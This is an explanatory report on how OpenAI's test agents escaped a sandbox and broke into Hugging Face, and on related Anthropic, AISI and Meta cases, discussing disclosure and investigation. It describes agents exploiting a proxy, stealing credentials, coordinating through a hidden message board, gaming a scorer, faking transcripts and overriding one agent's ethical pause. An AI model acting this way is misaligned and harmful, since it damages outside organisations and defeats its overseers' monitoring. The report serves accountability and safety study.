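# Disclosure and investigation after an AI developer's agent breaks into another organisation's systems

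## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and when each side knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice about it without naming a culprit, because it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI found out four days later that the attack had come from its own test. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then reported that agents in their own tests had also acted against outside parties.

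These cases started an argument about what a developer owes afterwards. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to pursue a task over many steps, often with nobody watching each step. The developer is the organisation that built or was running the agent. An affected party is any outside person or organisation whose systems, accounts or data the agent reached or tried to reach. An intrusion is access to a computer system without its owner's permission, whether or not any human intended it.

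### The evaluation and its sandbox

OpenAI was running an evaluation to test how well a model could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems built from real software flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, according to the news account *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). For each problem, an agent gets a program with a flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. A successful attack reveals a secret string, the flag, which the agent submits as proof.

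OpenAI turned some safeguards off because a model that refuses to write attack code would score low even if it were able to write it. In its first public account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models ran with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking work in its public products. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that same month, played a smaller part, running without its usual protections. This division of roles comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August, its fullest account of its side of events.

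Each agent worked inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other systems. OpenAI called the arrangement "highly isolated". It had one deliberate opening. Agents need to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, which fetched packages from public sources for the agents and stored copies. The agents could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet, so their isolation depended on Artifactory being secure.

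### From the sandbox to Hugging Face's servers

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page through Artifactory by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when it is first exploited. OpenAI had restarted its hacking evaluations the day before, after agents had taken over and then crashed an earlier installation of Artifactory. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that there had been warnings since May.

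The sandboxes also failed to isolate the agents from one another. On 8 July agents began leaving messages in the names of folders inside Artifactory. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), so hundreds of agents could use what any one of them found out.

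On 9 July the agents took control of a container run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company in New York. The customer's online application let anyone run code in it. The agents used the container as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. The same day they found a leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text and used it to enter a user's account on a service that OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1". They stored attack files there and, later, stolen data. On 10 July they came across 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face.

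The break-in proper began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and the agents uploaded datasets designed to abuse that processing. At 04:38 UTC, one of these datasets made a production server return parts of its own configuration, including credentials. At 16:07, another made a server run a command the agents had chosen. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single server process to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that work as one system) in under 13 hours.

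Through 12 July and into 13 July, the agents collected more credentials and copied private data and source code. They also edited a private source repository and submitted the change as a draft, but it never reached a release. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to its own summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of those actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, kept returning to the fact that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

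It was hard for Hugging Face to tell what the intrusion was for. "This guy is just looking at cybersecurity data sets," its co-founder Thomas Wolf remembered thinking when he first read the logs, in a feature that OODA Loop reproduced in *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded*. A server log shows which commands arrived, while an agent trace is a step-by-step record of the agent's run, including its instructions, its written reasoning (the chain of thought), its actions and their results. When one agent discovered the message board, its chain of thought included the line "We've found other agents!"

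OpenAI held those traces. Without them, Hugging Face inferred from the commands and the logs it could recover that the agents wanted to steal ExploitGym's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues, who read traces on OpenAI's premises, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This modest correction would have been very hard to make from Hugging Face's logs alone.

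### What the agents reached

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials had been accessed, but not whether customers' data was involved. By 27 July, it had determined that five customer datasets were accessed, all with names or files that pointed to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents had also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its published software packages were clean.

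OpenAI's August report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of the production server processes that handle datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, production databases and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to third-party services. They also took a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from one user's account. They then re-uploaded some of the private data to public pages on Hugging Face, in at least one case after encrypting it and splitting it into pieces.

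The agents took little customer data, and what they took was narrow in subject, but their access was broad. An ordinary criminal with the same keys could have done far more with them, so the count of five datasets is a poor measure of how serious the event was.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, flagged the compromise, and the company had shut the agents out by 13 July. The fixes it later listed included alerts that page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response was somewhat delayed because the intrusion began on a Saturday.

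Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on Thursday 16 July. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it wrote that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The company considered that the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or a freely downloadable one that had none. It did not consider that a laboratory's own test might have run out of control.

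OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It had not yet stopped its ExploitGym evaluations. The 17 July date comes from OpenAI's August report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, lists the contact under 16 July.

OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in partly by luck. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of its monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Staff began shutting the evaluation down at 17:37. As they followed the trail, they found Hugging Face credentials in the Organization 1 account, which the agents had used as a store. On 20 July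 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them, and that its own investigation had turned up both the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

OpenAI disclosed the breach in a public post on 21 July, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but it omits how OpenAI learned of the activity's connection to Hugging Face. Axios noted in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* that the day before that post, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub.

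| Date (July 2026) | Event | Days since agents reached the internet | Days since the first Hugging Face server gave up data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's sandbox | 0 | – |
| 11 | Hugging Face production server returns credentials | 3 | 0 |
| 13 | Intrusion at Hugging Face ends | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses, names no culprit | 8 | 5 |
| 17 | OpenAI makes contact as a customer | 9 | 6 |
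| 19 | Alert inside OpenAI | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | The two companies match the credentials | 12 | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI admits its models were responsible | 13 | 10 |

OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it knew its agents were responsible, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But the public disclosure came 13 days after the agents left Hugging Face's systems, and for nearly all of that time OpenAI did not know what they had done. As a result, Hugging Face spent the week after the intrusion ended investigating an unknown and presumably hostile attacker. OpenAI also left the evaluation that had produced the attack in place for six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and during that time agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

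The admission of 21 July gave almost none of these dates. Three days later Reuters, citing unnamed sources in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported that OpenAI had recognised the agent as its own only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, and that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI raised the alarm. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. OpenAI's August chronology confirms the central point of the Reuters story, the order of events.

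### The other affected parties

Hugging Face was the main victim, and the only one the public knew about for the first week after OpenAI's admission. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents had used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and had only read what was in the other two. OpenAI did not name the services. It also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had entered during other evaluations.

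The relay matches the Modal customer. *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agent Breached Second Company, Report Says* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Reuters that the agents had compromised this customer, but said that they had not compromised Modal's own platform. Because the distinction mattered to Modal's reputation, Hugging Face revised its published timeline on 29 July to make it clearer. The agents ran code with full control inside the customer's container from 9 July. The customer is not named in any of these accounts.

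The data store matches Organization 1. The agents used one user's account there from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI found no evidence that they harmed the service beyond that account. OpenAI has not named the organisation. The published reports also don't identify the owners of the two accounts that the agents only read, the Hugging Face users whose exposed credentials the agents obtained, or the owners of the dozens of third-party keys that the agents took from Hugging Face's servers.

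The agents exploited OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory software and, so far as anyone has reported, never entered JFrog's systems. OpenAI owed JFrog coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling a software maker privately about a flaw and delaying publication so that the maker can fix it first. OpenAI had reported one Artifactory flaw on 6 July, after the earlier takeover, and it reported the ones behind the escape later that month. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting "responsibly and immediately", though JFrog was writing about a customer and had its own product to defend. JFrog released a fix for everyone, but organisations that run Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, still had to install the upgrade themselves. OpenAI's test therefore created work for companies that had no connection with it.

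### What people disagree about

The dates are now mostly settled, but there is still disagreement about what should follow an event like this, starting with who should investigate. OpenAI had the traces, the staff who understood the evaluation and the authority to stop it, but it also had the most to lose from an unflattering account. Hugging Face had strong reasons to investigate, but its logs did not cover what happened inside OpenAI's systems, and in its own reconstruction it did not identify Artifactory as the software through which the agents had escaped.

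A post-mortem is a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Its value depends largely on whether it identifies the root cause, the underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened. An account of July could stop at the zero-day in Artifactory, or it could also explain why only a single piece of software contained hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards, or why nobody recognised what they were doing for twelve days. Publishing the agents' traces would help outsiders judge between those explanations, but the traces also contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. Hugging Face removed live credentials and hostnames from *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the detailed timeline it published on 27 July.

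People disagree about when a duty to report should start, and the table shows why. OpenAI would have been on time if the duty started when the developer knew, but nearly two weeks late if it started when the agent got out. The earlier start might have given OpenAI a stronger motive to watch its own tests. Either rule leaves open whether the affected parties, the authorities or the public should be told first.

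The break-in also raises the question of who should pay for the recovery. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials across its systems, hired forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. OpenAI's early response included a place for Hugging Face in its trusted-access programme, which lets defenders use its models for security work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Schneier, a security writer with no stake in either company's goodwill, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control.

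## The case for letting the developer investigate and report

The first reason to let the developer investigate is that it holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face had its server logs to work from, but in some other cases from 2026 the affected parties had not noticed that anything was wrong.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its old hacking evaluations for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found intrusions at three organisations, all by the second day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had detected anything. An outside investigator would probably not have found these intrusions, because nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to look for them.

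Developers also keep the records of how they trained a model, which matter for finding a root cause. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its research model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. One agent had to put a particular time stamp on a post on a practice social media site that had no control for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full privileges, took over the machine and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. OpenAI had therefore rewarded agents for breaking into things and then set them tasks that they could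 not solve honestly. An investigator working from Hugging Face's logs would have traced the attack no further than the flaw in Artifactory.

A developer that publishes quickly will get some things wrong. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that OpenAI's changes to its account do not show that public reporting failed, and that the real failure would be to change claims silently. OpenAI mostly made its changes openly. It put dated updates on 28 and 29 July above the original post and left the old wording in place. The only line it removed was an undated promise of a technical report, after the report was out.

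Some details have to wait until software makers have fixed the flaws. On 21 July OpenAI described the program its agents escaped through only as a "package registry cache proxy", and it named Artifactory a week later. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* counts nine catalogued flaws in Artifactory, eight of them credited to OpenAI researchers. Publishing the agents' methods in July would have let criminals use them against any organisation they could find still running the old version.

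The agents' records also contain other people's secrets. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had broken into, and to protect them it withheld all but one of the transcripts. A company that lost data through a weak password may reasonably want to tell its own customers before they read about it in a developer's post.

These reasons justify withholding particular details, such as an attack method for a few weeks while a flaw is unpatched, or a victim's name to protect its privacy. They don't justify withholding what the developer's own staff knew and when they knew it, which is what OpenAI disclosed last.

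### Who checked OpenAI's work

OpenAI brought in outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike, a security company that investigates break-ins. CrowdStrike was to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network, in Hugging Face's and to other outside parties, and to help work out what to change. American companies often hire forensic firms through their lawyers, partly because this can keep the findings out of later lawsuits. OpenAI had reason to expect legal trouble. The week it published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it over the incident, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported.

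CrowdStrike, an experienced firm, checked OpenAI's facts, but the August report contains no findings in CrowdStrike's own words. Readers must rely on OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed and whether it disagreed with anything.

Over several weeks, OpenAI changed how it described the role of the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 21 July OpenAI was briefing the committee on new security controls. A week later it promised to take the completed review to the committee, and by early August it was describing the review as conducted "with oversight from" the committee. According to the August report, the investigation and the fixes went through both the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders that makes recommendations to management. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent. It may well have been,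 but the report doesn't give the committee's conclusions, so readers can't tell whether the committee pressed for anything that management would rather have left out.

### OpenAI's four accounts

OpenAI explained the incident four times in 36 days. On 21 July it gave only an outline, called its findings preliminary, and said it wanted to help defenders understand what had happened. In its 28 July update it named Artifactory, admitted that its agents had entered accounts on other services, and corrected the impression that it had been testing an upcoming product. The next day it added that CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were involved.

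On 5 August two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. SC Media (2026) reported that they described the agents' message board and revealed that a similar incident inside OpenAI had preceded the attack by days. According to noze, the technical documents that the two companies had already published did not mention a channel between evaluation runs. This was a big omission, because a sandbox that keeps agents off the internet does not stop them from passing each other stolen credentials inside it. Until the talk, a reader could take the incident for an escape by a few persistent agents, which a better sandbox would prevent.

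On 18 August OpenAI also announced a partial training pause and new protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. In it OpenAI analysed how training had shaped the agents' behaviour and gave a table of events going back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file into Artifactory. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July agents had read 956 secrets stored in its own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

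Three claims changed a good deal between the first account and the last.

| | 21 July post | 28 July update | 5 August talk | 26 August report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties reached | Hugging Face | Also four accounts on four other services, and "a few accounts" in other evaluations | Hugging Face, an application hosted on Modal, Organization 1 | The same three in detail, plus earlier activity on Hugging Face in May |
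| Model that led | A "combination" of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | The second model is a research prototype never meant for release | An experimental, "highly persistent" model | The research model, with Sol's smaller part set out |
| Earliest sign noticed by staff | None given | None given | The Artifactory outage of 4 July | Late May |

The number of outside parties rose and then became harder to follow, because OpenAI described only two of the four outside accounts in its August report. The report did disclose for the first time that an agent had used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential on 13 May to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used more exposed credentials to create a repository on the site and set up a relay there for reaching the rest of the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in, but its agents had been using strangers'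 Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

In a separate case, OpenAI disclosed in an August post quoted by Willison (2026) that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside testing company, because the site's address happened to match the name of a fictional target.

OpenAI's account of which model led the attack became more precise, and also more convenient for OpenAI. The correction of 28 July mattered because "pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers. By August, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a model it would never sell, rather than to Sol, which it was selling. The detail in the report supports this, but Sol agents also took part. One repeated the attack on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

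Two statements in the July update were true but less informative than they seemed. OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report revealed that on 19 July another internal model had regained administrator access to Artifactory, inside OpenAI's own network. It was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though OpenAI stresses that it was a distinct model with different later training. OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that it had deactivated the research prototype. The next day it found and shut down another version from the same model family that was still in light use.

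The third claim, about warnings, changed the most. In the July post OpenAI gave no date for noticing anything odd and mentioned no earlier warning. At Black Hat it disclosed one. Staff looking into the 4 July outage had found that agents had compromised Artifactory, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In the August report OpenAI set out three warnings:

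- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool detected an agent checking many machines for a way in. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
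- On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user inside Artifactory, along with plug-ins that let agents run commands. They rebuilt the system, and OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. But its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. That information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. This was an ordinary management failure that a better sandbox wouldn't have prevented.

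OpenAI described this failure in two ways on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have", which admits fault in a way that "could have" does not.

OpenAI's investigators may not have heard about the late-May observation when they wrote the first post. But they almost certainly knew about the events of 5 July, when the company opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and then reported a flaw to JFrog. Mentioning these events on 21 July would not have helped an attacker or exposed a victim.

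### The new response plan

OpenAI's new incident-response plan addresses the decision of 27 June. Before the attack, OpenAI had systems that checked its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It now requires them for every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

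The plan also has to specify which teams respond to an alert, who can halt or restart a run, and who coordinates notice to affected parties. OpenAI promises notice only "where appropriate" and sets no deadline for it. Parts of the plan were unfinished in August, including a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done. Monitors tend to perform worse on new incidents than on ones that have already been studied.

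### How three other organisations reported on themselves

Anthropic's three incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

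Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It halted its hacking evaluations on the first day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. But the oldest of these intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic might not have looked at all if OpenAI had kept quiet.

Anthropic's July report was also incomplete, and in places it understated what its models had done. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked. The July report had covered stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion.

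The bigger correction was about why the models had done it. In July Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends, because Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic later tested this by restarting the models from points partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 carried on attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which Anthropic had presented in July as a hopeful sign because it stopped by itself, kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

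Both sides of the argument can cite this. Anthropic ran experiments that nobody else could run, then published results that weakened its own defence. But for several weeks the public had only the more flattering version and could not check it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much quicker to notice what its agents were doing. AISI counts as the developer here because it was running the agents, although other organisations had built the models. The activity started on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within about an hour.

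AISI's *Incident Report* followed on 4 August. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations. The report lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

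AISI admitted that it had given the agents internet access on purpose and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also admitted that some of its prompts were wrongly set up, so that agents treated going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. Admitting this was probably easier for AISI than for the companies, since it sells no models and other organisations had built the ones that misbehaved. But it set the companies a good example by working with GitHub, where much of this took place, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted before it published.

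Meta disclosed the least. Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August a Meta spokesperson confirmed a breach and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), Meta did not specify the model, though it had released Muse Spark 1.1 to the public the month before.

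Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a United States senator, sent Meta's chief executive a long list of questions. She asked when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the affected organisation, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether it was confident it had found the full extent of the access. Anthropic had answered the first two of these questions in its original post.

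| | What led to the discovery | From first known activity to detection | From detection to publication | Named | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal alert, then Hugging Face's reply | 11 days after agents reached the internet | 2 days | Hugging Face; later JFrog and Modal | Organization 1, owners of other accounts |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months; about 7 for the January case | 6 days for the first three cases | Irregular, PyPI | Affected organisations, most transcripts |
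| AISI | Internal alert | 3 days | 7 days | GitHub, the models' makers | The software project and the people targeted |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Irregular | Affected organisation, dates |

All three organisations that gave dates published within about a week of discovering what had happened. The longer delays came before discovery, when nobody was watching.

### Irregular's part

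Irregular builds and hosts hacking tests for AI companies, so the same fault affected several developers. Its unsigned post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, is evasive about who was at fault. It introduces Irregular as a partner of "the world's top frontier AI labs", then refers to "a few interactions" in which internet access "was unintentionally made available", without saying who made the mistake. The post does acknowledge that models took "offensive security actions in the real world", which is a serious admission for a testing company.

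According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were. In Anthropic's case, that is hard to reconcile with a report that its models got in through weak passwords and other basic weaknesses.

The developers did not agree on who was at fault. Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies and committed to fixing things as if it were responsible. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed and that there were "no current open issues". Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during an Irregular test, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular's statement about open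 issues may have meant only that it had repaired its test environment. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

This weakens the argument that the developer holds the evidence. Anthropic had the transcripts, but Irregular had built the environment and knew which other companies had used it. Four developers reported separately, over weeks, on what was largely one fault, and each described only its own share.

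### Scope and timing

The main objection to self-investigation is that the developer decides what counts as part of the incident and when the public hears about it. OpenAI's record supports this objection. It took 36 days to disclose the warnings of May and June. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the warnings fell outside their remit. OpenAI also limited its own report to technical lessons and said that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. OpenAI alone was therefore left to examine why the evaluation was allowed to continue on 27 June.

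The best reply is that a developer has less control over the story than this suggests. Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, and Reuters had the order of events within three days of the first post, so a false account would have been risky. The companies' accounts also became less favourable to them over time. OpenAI admitted that its staff had let a flagged evaluation continue, and Anthropic gave up its best excuse. Outside control could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic went through its old runs voluntarily, and a company might prefer not to do that if it expected to lose control of the investigation as soon as it found something.

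The reply is convincing for Hugging Face, which had logs to compare with OpenAI's story. It is much less convincing for the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, because those Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and so could not contradict its account. The prospect of an outside reader improved that account. Anthropic's staff came across the transcripts that led to the January intrusion while assembling files to share with METR.

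A supporter of self-investigation can accept all this and still want the developer to do the first reconstruction of events, provided that someone else sets the period it must cover and the publication deadline. OpenAI's engineers were the right people to work out how the agents got through Artifactory, but they were badly placed to judge their colleagues' decision to leave the evaluation running.

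## The case for releasing the agents' full records, and the security objection

Outsiders could check a developer's account if the developer published the records behind it. On 25 July, shortly after meeting OpenAI's executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for this kind of "radical transparency" in a post on X (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened" (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*), and he also asked for computing power. OpenAI promised a technical report, but as of 27 July it had not publicly agreed to release any traces (Ticong, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, 2026).

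*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported several similar calls the day before Delangue's post. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail about the incident and more visibility into how AI companies use their own models internally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to explore. OpenAI later let him and two other researchers read about 1,300 of the traces.

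Some of these people had something to gain, though their questions were still good. Schulman's company competes with OpenAI. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models and data openly. It was also a founding member of an industry alliance for open models, which Nvidia launched without OpenAI the day after Delangue's post. Delangue's request was more modest than "radical transparency" sounds, because he asked OpenAI for redacted traces, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*.

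### What only the traces could answer

Many of the questions people asked in July could be answered without traces. Penligent, a security company, listed eight things that OpenAI had not disclosed, including which models took part, how they got out and what they reached. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed nearly all of these in written reports by the end of August.

Schulman asked harder questions about whether the "top-level agent" knew about the hacking or its subagents had drifted away from its values, and about how it had rationalised what it did. The traces showed that there was no top-level agent. The agents were separate runs, each with its own task, that had found one another. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a word that OpenAI redacted, became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimated that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while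 it was active.

The traces also show how a message from one agent could overcome another's doubts. In an excerpt that OpenAI published in August, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Hugging Face's logs would show only a short gap between two commands.

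HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) shows how far an investigator could get without the agents' reasoning. During the attack, HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were leaving tools and stolen data, and retrieved 510 files. The files showed that the attacker had written the same login procedure at least three times and fired one exploit at six copies of a program within six minutes. HiddenLayer concluded that the attacker had great ability, poor memory and no coherent strategy. It suggested several explanations, including many copies of a model running in parallel, but could not choose between them. The traces settled the question by showing that about 700 agents had taken part.

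OpenAI's summaries leave the agents' motives unclear. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In a post published the same day, it explained that most of the agents already had the secret string they needed and kept attacking because they thought the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face. To learn how many agents had each motive, a reader needs the traces or an account from someone who has read them.

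Excerpts are a poor substitute for the full records because the developer chooses them. OpenAI's post quotes several agents that refused to join the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical", but readers could not have worked out from OpenAI's excerpts what share of the agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it.

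The traces are also imperfect evidence. Some agents learned to fake their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts. The cases they caught were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, and none recorded when individual actions happened. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour, as Anthropic learned when it reran its own incidents. The traces would not show why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

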